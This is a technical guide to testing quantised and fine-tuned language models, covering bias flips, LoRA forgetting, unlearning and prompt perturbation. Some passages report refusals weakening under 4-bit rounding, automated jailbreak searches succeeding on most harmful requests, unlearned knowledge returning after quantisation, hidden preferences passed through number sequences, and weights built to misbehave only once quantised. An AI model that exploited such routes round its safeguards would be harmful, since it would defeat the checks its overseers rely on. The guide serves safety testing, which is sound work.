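Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, made five quantised copies of each of ten models and compared them with the originals on 13 datasets. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out, as they did with the answer flips that Dutta and colleagues measured.

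The 21% figure comes from five-turn conversations, where a small early difference can affect the final response. A separate model, LLaMA Guard 3, judged those responses, and the researchers warn that it raised many false alarms on two of the other open-ended datasets. On two datasets with fixed answer options, which need no judge, 13% to 14% of responses changed.

Quantisation mostly changed responses about which the original model was uncertain. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 here when all the probability is on one option and 1 when the options are equally likely. On most datasets, responses with entropy below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time, while those above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain and then quantised it, more of its responses changed, so uncertainty seems to help cause changes as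 well as predict them. Copies with 4-bit weights had four to six times as many changes as 8-bit copies. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Total bias can also stay stable while bias for different social groups changes in opposite directions. Within a single model, bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improved by as much as 14% for others.

### Disagreement between precisions as a sign of error

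If quantisation mostly changes uncertain answers, disagreement between two copies of a model might reveal which answers are wrong. Khan and T tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a copy with fewer bits was given the same prompt. They used the difference between the two copies' probabilities as a warning score. They judged each score by the chance that it was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

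| Warning score for Qwen3-0.6B | Result |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's own answer | 0.682 |
| Best disagreement score between precisions | 0.684 |
| Disagreement after shifting the order of the options | 0.732 |

The second copy added almost no information beyond the first copy's own probabilities. The result was similar for Qwen3-1.7B. Prompting the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, but required reading about a third more data from memory than running the best lower-precision copy.

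Disagreement with the badly damaged 3-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B was misleading. The copy answered almost at random, so it disagreed most with confident answers, which were more often right. One of its disagreement scores reached only 0.41. Random noise of the same size as 4-bit rounding error was about as informative as the rounding itself, so the weak signal probably has little to do with quantisation in particular. The tests used small models with simulated rounding, and larger models may behave differently. For now, testers can use the reference model's own entropy to find the answers most likely to change.

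### Free generation and refusals

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage that appears when a model writes text. The software usually compares the probabilities of the listed options, so a model can score well even if it can no longer write a coherent sentence. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) compared multiple-choice tests with tests of generated text on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights.

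| Test of Qwen3-1.7B | 16-bit | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, options scored | 31.0% | 28.4% | 25.9% |
| Social bias questions, options scored | 50.4% | 50.3% | 47.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, free generation | 42.6% | 38.8% | 23.2% |
| Programming, free generation | 41.5% | 38.4% | 9.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 56.7% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| Repetitive responses to those requests | 3.1% | 7.6% | 42.0% |

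The INT4 copy lost at most about five points when the software scored fixed answer options, but it lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and 32 on programming. The AWQ copy, also nominally 4-bit, lost about three points on programming.

The apparent rise in harmful compliance is hard to interpret because some responses counted as compliant were also incoherent. A language model judged whether each of 450 responses fulfilled the harmful request, and a separate check counted a response as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The two INT4 figures, 77.6% and 42.0%, add up to 119.6%, so at least 19.6% of the responses must have counted as both. Some of these may still contain harmful information, but others may only have failed to refuse, like the one Agnihotri and colleagues quote, which repeats the same phrase about "insinuating". The figures therefore show that refusals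 became less frequent, but they don't establish a 21-point rise in useful harmful answers.

The 4-billion-weight model remained coherent, and its losses were smaller. With INT4, its success rate on ordinary user requests fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, and it complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose from 14.7% to 19.0% with INT4 but fell to 11.0% with AWQ.

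Each of these tests had only 300 prompts. Treating the two versions as separate samples gives a 95% margin of error of about eight points for the change in deception and six for the change in harmful compliance. The rise in deception is larger than chance would usually produce, but the four-point changes in harmful compliance are not. Comparing the responses prompt by prompt would narrow the margins, but with several tests and three quantised copies, one or two large differences could still arise by chance.

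### Long inputs and other languages

Most of these results come from short prompts in English. Liu and colleagues found that the larger models lost less than one point with a 4-bit cache even when they wrote more than 10,000 tokens, but the prompts were short problems. The finding may not hold for long inputs such as contracts, because the model may have to find one sentence that appeared only once, whereas a model writing a long solution can restate the facts it needs.

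A simplified calculation shows why long inputs might be more sensitive. Attention gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares with the same formula that turns a model's output scores into probabilities. Suppose the token that holds the answer scores 8 and every other token scores 0. The answer token gets 97% of the attention among 100 other tokens, and 75% among 1,000. If rounding the cache lowers its score to 7.5, its shares fall to 95% and 64%. The same rounding error lowers the share by two points in the short text and about 11 in the long one. Real models have many layers and can partly compensate, so the calculation is a reason to test long inputs but does not predict how large the loss will be.

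The calibration data is a likely source of problems in languages other than English. *QuantForge* calibrated its models on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of mostly English web pages. GPTQ reduces the error on those passages, so it may do little to preserve weights that matter mainly for Korean or Arabic. Liu and colleagues found AWQ less sensitive than GPTQ to the choice of calibration data.

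Jokar explains that in mixture-of-experts models, rarely used experts may receive too few calibration tokens for the software to estimate their errors properly. If text in another language relies on experts that English text seldom uses, those experts could lose the most accuracy. Operators can include their users' languages in the calibration data, but they need to test the model on different texts.

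### A test set for quantised models

An average score on general benchmarks would miss many of these failures. About 300 prompts of each kind below would be a reasonable start. If none of 300 representative prompts produces a given failure, its true rate is probably below 1%.

| Prompts | What to record | Failure they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the reference is uncertain, and a separate random sample | Drops and gains | Changes that cancel out in the average |
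| The same questions with fixed options and with free answers | Both scores, and the share of repetitive text | Loss of coherence that option scoring hides |
| Hard reasoning problems | Accuracy, length, answers cut off at the limit, and right answers abandoned | Overthinking and endless loops |
| Instructions that software can check | Share followed | A collapse in one ability |
| Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Refusals, useful answers and garbled text, counted separately | Weaker safeguards or needless refusals |
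| Questions that differ only in the social group they mention | Changes for each group | Opposite shifts in bias |
| Long documents with the answer near the start, middle or end | Accuracy by length and position | Damage from a quantised cache |
| The same questions in every language that users write in | Accuracy, and whether the reply is in the right language | Losses confined to one language |

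The uncertain questions are included to find changes quickly, so their flip rate will be higher than the rate users would experience. Only the random sample can provide an estimate of that everyday rate, and only if it resembles real use. For the reasoning problems, the length limit should match the one in production, because a more generous limit can let the model finish answers that would be cut off for users.

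Tests of the quantised copy need to use the same activation and cache precision as production. A copy that passes with a 16-bit cache could still fail when the operator switches to a 4-bit cache to fit longer documents into memory.

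## Testing a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is meant to change some of a model's outputs, so the tester has to separate intended changes from damage. The most studied kind of damage is forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reference model had. Many operators choose LoRA partly because they expect it to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight.

### What LoRA adds to the weights

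Each layer of a model multiplies its input, a row of numbers x, by a weight matrix W. With LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, added to the frozen W, the layer computes

x(W + BA)

The software also multiplies BA by a constant, which this formula treats as part of B. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the reference.

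Now suppose a typo changes the layer's input from x to x + e. The layer's output then changes by

e(W + BA) = eW + eBA

Li and colleagues call eW the direct part and eBA the adapter-mediated part. The adapter-mediated part can add to the direct part or cancel some of it. For example, a layer might have two inputs, a W that passes both through unchanged, a B equal to the column (1, 0), and a disturbance e of (0.1, 0).

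- If A is the row (2, 0), the adapter contributes (0.2, 0) and the total disturbance is (0.3, 0), three times the original.
- If A is (−0.8, 0), the adapter contributes (−0.08, 0) and the disturbance shrinks to (0.02, 0).
- If the disturbance is (0, 0.1) instead, it passes through unchanged in both cases, because this adapter responds only to the first input.

This adapter has rank 1, the lowest possible, but nothing limits how large A can become. A low-rank adapter can act in only a few directions, but it can act strongly in them, so it can still change the model's behaviour a lot. Some robust training methods therefore also limit the adapter's size.

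In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke each weight matrix in trained models into directions ranked by strength. LoRA had often added a few strong directions unlike any in the original matrix, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never had. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders seem to cause part of the forgetting.

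### A test with three sets of prompts

The insurer that fine-tunes an assistant to sort claims would need three sets of prompts.

| Set | Examples | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Target task | Claims that were not in the training data | More correct answers than the reference |
| Unrelated tasks | Arithmetic, general knowledge, programming | Few drops, and no fall in the score |
| Behaviours that must survive | Harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, instructions to answer in a fixed format | The same refusals, the same help and the same format |

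The tester runs both models on every set, first with clean prompts and then with the same perturbed ones. Suppose the reference model sorts 60% of clean claims correctly and 55% of claims with typos, while the fine-tuned model scores 85% and 74%. The fine-tuned model is better on both, but typos lower its score by 11 points, or 13% of its clean score, compared with 5 points, or 8%, for the reference model.

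A single training run is not enough, because the order of the examples and some of the starting values are random. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each method. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference was 1.2 to 3.0 points, or about 0.9 either way. With the same spread between runs, one seed per method would give a margin of about 3.4 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. Five seeds per method would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points.

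The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered even more. On validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the rate fixed in advance than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. A poorly chosen rate could therefore account for LoRA's whole deficit.

### How well LoRA learns

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After training on programming questions and answers, the fully fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of test problems at its best. LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. But on three unrelated tests of common sense and science, the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9% and the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4%.

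The title describes those results well, but not all the others. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. On mathematics questions, it came within a point of full fine-tuning but forgot nearly as much, and Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning's trade-off slightly better there.

Later work has mostly confirmed that LoRA can learn as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that it does so when the adapters cover all layers, especially the large feed-forward layers that hold most of the weights, and have enough capacity for the training data. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts at least one at a disadvantage.

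Thinking Machines suggest a rough way to estimate capacity. Memorising text takes about one bit per token, and a network can store about two bits per weight. A dataset of 100 million tokens would then need at most 50 million trained weights, which an adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B reaches at a rank just under 20. But Biderman and colleagues' programming data had only 73 million tokens, and rank 64 was still not enough to match full fine-tuning on generated programs. Thinking Machines measured loss on fixed text instead, and acknowledge that they cannot yet predict accurately when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning.

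O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine models with up to 32 billion weights on data from four customers of their company, Baseten. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the rate for full fine-tuning, so the factor of ten is not universal. They also found that training for more than about two passes through the data eroded general instruction-following without improving the task results, which an operator who tests only the target task would miss.

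### Whether LoRA forgets less

The claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning has not held up as well. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many learning rates and saved the models at several points during training. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, a fully fine-tuned version had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they compared only models trained at the best learning rate for the new task, as Biderman and colleagues had done, LoRA again appeared to forget less. Lowering the learning rate can also reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning.

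That result depends on using the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as in the model's original training. The Llama-2-7B test also covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning slightly better, so it does not show whether LoRA's advantage on programming would disappear at that size.

Other studies disagree on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning loses more old answers, largely because they compare models that have learned different amounts. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods when Qwen2.5-1.5B learned about as many new answers with each, and neither was consistently better. On MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with both methods, but lost 176 old ones with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, it learned 193 and lost 286 with LoRA, and learned 191 and lost 264 with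 full fine-tuning.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger difference. When BERT learned several tasks one after another, average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But final accuracy was lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, and a model that has learned less on a task has less to forget. Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a similar model, RoBERTa, on six tasks in sequence. They merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, so the intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA model lost its earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

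LoRA compares well with other methods that train few weights. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it had the lowest average forgetting of six such methods in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it had the most forgetting, after the selection procedure picked an unusually high learning rate. The fairest test is therefore to train models with each method at several learning rates and compare forgetting among those that do equally well on the target task.

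### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

A tester can check only a small part of what a general model could do before fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that measurements on the new task alone can help to predict forgetting elsewhere. They took the prompts from the new task and averaged the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference:

average of KL(reference‖fine-tuned) over new-task prompts

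They first tested this on a small image network that could recognise both handwritten digits and clothes. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 80% for total variation and at most 58% for the size of the weight changes. For a language model with 3 billion weights, KL divergence explained 71%.

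That relationship is strong, but measuring KL cannot replace the other two sets of prompts. The remaining 29% could include a serious loss in one ability, and the six tests behind the average did not measure refusals. There is also no agreed KL threshold for unacceptable forgetting. KL is more useful when several training runs do equally well on the target task, because the run with the lowest KL is the best one to test first.

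### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model both ways on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When both versions did about equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them.

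They attribute this to the source of the answers. Suppose the reference model solves a kind of problem by a short correct method 40% of the time and by a long correct method 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. Two training runs each raise accuracy to 98%.

| Training | Short method | Long method | Wrong | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for any correct answer | 65.3% | 32.7% | 2% | 0.90 nats |
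| Examples that all use the long method | 2% | 96% | 2% | 2.08 nats |

The reward in reinforcement learning does not favour either correct method, so the model can keep its old balance between them, whereas the examples in supervised training force it to abandon a method that worked. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in the image network by training it on the correct set of labels closest to its existing answers, out of all the correct sets. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on how far the answers move the model and not on the algorithm itself.

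*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. It often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised training on correct answers that the original model had written still caused forgetting. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Operators can therefore get much of the reduction in forgetting without full reinforcement learning.

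### When models trained by reinforcement learning forget more

A September 2026 study, *No Free Efficiency*, seems to contradict this. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues compared a conventionally trained mathematics model with two models trained using simplified reinforcement learning recipes. They describe these recipes as skipping the usual supervised stage and the penalty for moving away from the original model. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on film reviews and tested each model's mathematics again.

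| 7-billion-weight model | Average of seven mathematics tests, before and after | School mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct (conventional) | 56.1% → 55.2% | 95.4% → 94.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (simplified) | 53.9% → 47.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |
| PRIME (simplified) | 53.7% → 20.8% | 89.7% → 41.8% |

Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues measured which older abilities a model loses during reinforcement learning, while *No Free Efficiency* measures how easily later supervised training overwrites a finished model's abilities. Both results may be right, because reinforcement learning could preserve older abilities while leaving the newly trained one easy to overwrite.

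The designs also differ in how well they isolate the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues started both kinds of training from the same model and used dozens of settings. *No Free Efficiency* used finished models from different developers and reported a single seed for the film-review training. It describes all three models as based on the same mathematics model, but the full name of the SimpleRL model, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, suggests that it came from the general Qwen2.5. The gap between the two simplified models is also much larger than the gap between SimpleRL and the conventional model. The paper associates the larger losses with the recipes but does not claim that any one missing component caused them. In a pair of 32-billion-weight models, the simplified one also lost more, falling from 58.0% to 43.6%, while the conventional one fell from 61.5% to 58.2%.

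The simplified models were also less robust before the film-review training. Mathematics problems rewritten to mislead a model lowered accuracy by 10 points for the conventional model and by 16 to 17 points for the other two. An automated search for prompts that bypass refusals succeeded on 92% of harmful requests with the conventional model and 99% to 100% with the other two. The search also needed more attempts on the conventional model.

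Narrow training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Training on film reviews lowered PRIME's score on school mathematics by 48 points, so at least 48% of its answers there changed from right to wrong. The reviews contain no mathematics, and the adapters had a rank of only 8 and covered only the attention layers. A tester cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model could no longer solve the problems or had stopped stating a final answer that the marking program could read. To distinguish the two, the tester can record separately whether each response contains a readable answer and whether that answer is correct.

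## Testing a model that was fine-tuned and then quantised

Operators often fine-tune a model and then quantise it. Measuring the two effects separately and adding them can give a badly wrong estimate of the combined effect, because rounding can erase or enlarge a small fine-tuning update.

### How rounding changes an update

With a quantisation step of 0.1, a weight of 0.12 rounds to 0.1. If fine-tuning adds 0.02, the new weight of 0.14 still rounds to 0.1 and the update disappears. If it adds 0.05, the new weight of 0.17 rounds to 0.2, so the quantised weight moves by 0.1, twice the update.

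If five weights of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, which all round to 0.1, each receive an update of 0.02, only the last crosses the boundary at 0.15 and rounds to 0.2. The average change after rounding is still 0.02, but four updates are lost and the fifth is five times its intended size. When weights lie evenly between the boundaries, the share whose rounded value changes is roughly the update divided by the step, so an update of a hundredth of a step changes about one weight in 100.

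Rounding preserves the average only because the weights started at different points. If all five had started at exactly 0.10, rounding would have erased every update. This can happen when someone fine-tunes a model released in low precision, then rounds it back to the same format.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, expanded DeepSeek-V3 from its released 8-bit format to 16 bits and fine-tuned it to chat in a particular style. Fine-tuning raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale from 0 to 2. Rounding the fine-tuned model to 8 bits cut the score to 1.081, although general ability held steady. Choosing step sizes to minimise the rounding error cut the score to as little as 0.260, close to the original model's score.

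Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to the small size of the updates. The release format probably contributed. The step sizes with the least error are likely to be close to the developer's own, which round small updates back to the original weights. Step sizes chosen to preserve the direction of the updates restored the style score to as much as 1.761. The test used one small training set, but it is a reason not to assume that 8-bit rounding is harmless after fine-tuning.

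### A two-by-two comparison

To measure how fine-tuning and quantisation interact, the tester needs four versions of the model: the original and the fine-tuned model, each at full and low precision. Suppose the insurer from the previous section runs all four on the same 1,000 claims.

| Claims sorted correctly | 16 bits | 4 bits | Effect of quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
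| Fine-tuned model | 85% | 76% | −9 points |
| Effect of fine-tuning | +25 points | +18 points | −7 points |

Adding the separate effects to the original score predicts 60 + 25 − 2 = 83%, but the real score is 76%. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = (76 − 58) − (85 − 60) = −7 points

Without the 4-bit original, the insurer would see only a nine-point loss and might conclude that the quantisation method is generally poor. But the original model loses only two points when quantised with the same method, so the other seven come from what fine-tuning had added.

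The tester can calculate the interaction's margin of error from the individual claims. On each claim, each version scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the same formula combines these scores into one value. For example, a claim that only the 16-bit fine-tuned model sorts correctly gets (0 − 0) − (1 − 0) = −1. These values average −0.07. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 points, and the 95% margin is about ±3 points. This margin accounts only for the choice of claims, so the tester should also repeat the comparison with several fine-tuning runs.

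The tester should run all four versions with the same prompts and software, and use the same rounding method for both quantised versions. If the operator used LoRA, the adapter can either be merged into the weights before rounding or kept at 16 bits beside a quantised original, which leaves the update unrounded. The two arrangements may behave differently, so the tester should use the one that will run in production.

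### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, from a finished model. Developers usually keep the updates small to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding the weights during quantisation can erase the updates.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models trained with methods designed to also preserve other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as plain rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, because its steps are 16 times smaller than those of 4-bit rounding.

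In February 2026, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues tried to make unlearning survive quantisation by concentrating it in LoRA adapters (*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*). LoRA works with higher learning rates, so it can produce larger updates. They merged the adapters into the weights before quantising the model.

The table compares the two studies on the novels. Both used an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the novels' text and penalises changes to predictions on related material. The scores measure overlap with the true text or the correct answer, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

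| Study and score | Before unlearning, full precision → 4 bits | After unlearning, full precision → 4 bits | Points removed by unlearning, full precision → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, continuing passages word for word | 99.8 → 85.3 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 86.8 → 9.7 |
| 2024, answering questions | 59.4 → 36.8 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 44.3 → 2.2 |
| 2026, answering questions, all weights trained | 47.12 → 36.35 | 34.62 → 23.64 | 12.50 → 12.71 |
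| 2026, answering questions, LoRA | 47.12 → 36.35 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 47.12 → 36.35 |

In the 2024 study, rounding undid nearly all the unlearning. Another table in the paper gives the first unlearned score as 23.8 instead of 13.0, which would not change this conclusion. In the 2026 study, the model trained without LoRA had unlearned much less before rounding, but rounding did not undo that unlearning. Rounding lowered its score by 11.0 points, about as much as it lowered the original model's score.

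In this comparison, no knowledge returned without LoRA, so the results on the novels do not establish that LoRA stopped it from returning. LoRA did make the model forget more at full precision, and the forgetting lasted at 4 bits. The smaller number of points removed at 4 bits in the last row is not a reversal, because the score was zero and could not fall further.

LoRA also better preserved the knowledge the model was meant to keep. The score for that knowledge fell from 62.19 to 50.30 with LoRA and from 62.14 to 44.13 without it. With a different unlearning method, the 4-bit score was 58.10 with LoRA and 50.17 without it. On the news articles, however, the method in the table barely worked. Unlearning with LoRA lowered the question-answering score only from 63.72 to 60.11.

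Other measurements confirm that unlearning updates are tiny. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) found that over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. Its rounding step of about 0.27 was much coarser than in methods that give each small group of weights its own step. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, and found that updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between values. By the arithmetic above, updates that small would change the rounded value of at most about 2% of the weights.

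Sadhu and colleagues also found much less recovery than the 2024 study. Rounding raised accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by at most 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods whose results survived rounding had mostly changed the model very little, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. A tester should therefore check that unlearning worked at full precision before counting its survival as a success. With Sadhu and colleagues' own method, which enlarges selected updates to at least the width of the gap, accuracy on those questions fell by a further 0.04 after rounding.

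Some newer methods also resist reversal. *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised scores on forgotten news articles by 4.7 points for continuing passages and 9.4 points for answering questions. On the novels, the score for continuing passages barely changed and the score for answering questions fell by 5.4 points.

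### Memorised strings

Rounding can also make a model lose information that its owner never tried to remove. In *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, Kapelinskio and Kreutzo (2026) mixed 100 invented business emails into the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.2-1B. Each email contained a random ten-character reference number and appeared between 3 and 100 times. They then gave the model the start of each email and checked whether it completed the reference number.

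Over three training runs, the 16-bit model reproduced 30.3% of the numbers. A copy in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration data, reproduced 5.3%. Copies made with GPTQ and AWQ reproduced none.

GPTQ did not erase the fine-tuning update. The median ratio of the update after rounding to the update before rounding was 1.02. Kapelinskio and Kreutzo trace the loss to positions where the model was uncertain. Where a memorised number began, the 16-bit model gave its preferred token an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.9999 in the emails' standard wording. AWQ changed the chosen token at 78% of the positions where a number began and at none of the positions in the standard wording. Q4_K_M changed it at 48% and 0.3% of these positions, respectively.

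A long string is more vulnerable to these errors, because one wrong token makes the whole string wrong. Suppose a reference number takes five tokens and each has the same independent chance of surviving quantisation. At a 22% chance per token, as with AWQ, the whole number survives 0.05% of the time. At 52%, as with Q4_K_M, it survives 3.8% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The standard wording survives because the preferred token is too far ahead of the alternatives for the same rounding error to change the choice. Other emails were in between, with AWQ changing 30% of tokens, but ordinary text, unlike a reference number, is often still usable after a word changes.

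It is less clear why GPTQ and AWQ disrupted the strings more than Q4_K_M. Kapelinskio and Kreutzo suggest that calibration shifts rounding errors towards parts of the model that the calibration text rarely activates, and that rare tokens depend on those parts. But the AWQ model also reproduced no numbers when the calibration data consisted only of the invented emails, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

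The size of the update mattered here too. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 16-bit models reproduced 23% to 28% of the numbers, but copies quantised with Q4_K_M or AWQ reproduced none. With a learning rate ten times higher, the Q4_K_M copy of a model with 3 billion weights reproduced 25% of the numbers and the AWQ copy reproduced 7%.

Quantisation is still not a dependable privacy measure. In a single run with a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model, the AWQ copy reproduced 6% of the numbers and the Q4_K_M copy reproduced 24%. Text memorised in the original training can also survive rounding. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) rounded three Pythia models to NF4 and tested them on passages they were known to reproduce. The models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights still reproduced 39%, 27% and 72% as many passages as before. A tester worried about private data has to try to extract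 it from the quantised copy itself.

### Preferences that rounding strengthens or weakens

Quantisation may change the behaviour that fine-tuning produced even when the fine-tuning update survives almost intact. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it write number sequences. They then used LoRA to fine-tune other copies on those sequences, and these copies picked up the preference even though the sequences contained no mention of pandas. Control models trained on numbers from a neutral copy did not. Masud and Shefa then asked all the models to name their favourite animal.

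| Probability of answering "panda" | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control models | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Trained on the panda copy's numbers, first run | 53.1% | 60.9% | 27.9% |
| Same training, second run | 55.8% | 66.9% | 29.5% |

This is a two-by-two comparison for each rounding method, with the controls in place of the original model. In the first run, the training added 35.8 points at 16 bits, 44.0 with HQQ and 9.8 with NF4. HQQ strengthened the preference to 1.23 times its 16-bit size, and NF4 weakened it to 0.27 times.

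Both methods preserved more than 99% of the update along its original direction, and the overall size of their rounding errors differed by only about 4%. The 99% figure is a sum over billions of weights, so it can stay close to 100% while individual updates vanish or grow, as with the five weights above. To test whether the arrangement of the errors mattered, Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights without changing their sizes. Across four shuffles, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit size.

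The preference was much more stable in models trained on text that openly praised pandas, staying at 0.98 to 1.04 times its 16-bit size under the same two 4-bit methods. But these models reached a similar preference after only nine training steps, compared with 342 for the others, so the difference in stability may come from the size of the update rather than the hidden way the other models learned the preference. The experiment covers only one model, one harmless preference and two training runs.

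Refusals can be just as sensitive to the exact pattern of errors. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made one small chat model more compliant with harmful requests in one test and a second less compliant in a different test, while random errors of the same size had almost no average effect. Testing one 4-bit method therefore cannot replace testing another. Attackers can also prepare weights that make a model produce unwanted outputs only after quantisation, so safety tests have to run on the exact copy that users will receive.

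## Testing with reworded and noisy prompts

A benchmark has one fixed wording for each question, but users write with typos, odd spacing and their own phrasing. To measure how much this matters, a tester gives the model several versions of every question, all with the same correct answer, and records how often the result changes.

Researchers noticed early that a prompt's wording affects scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes two studies from 2024. One ran 6.5 million prompts across 20 models and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. The other found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an old Meta model. Later studies test newer models and more kinds of changes to prompts, but their findings differ on how much of the sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the way their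 answers are marked.

### Designing the test

1. Choose the families of perturbation. The table lists five common ones, with the ways in which each can accidentally change the question.

| Family | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Which city is Austrlaia's capital?" | The typo falls on a number, a formula or the word "not" |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the question | The marks look like part of a quotation |
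| Added context | A persona, an emotional appeal or an irrelevant sentence | The addition hints at an answer |
| Paraphrase | "Name the capital of Australia." | A technical term loses its meaning, or the question becomes clearer |
| Answer order | The same options, shuffled | Options such as "Both A and B" refer to positions |

2. Set the strength, such as the share of words with a typo, and test several levels. Results from one level say little about another.

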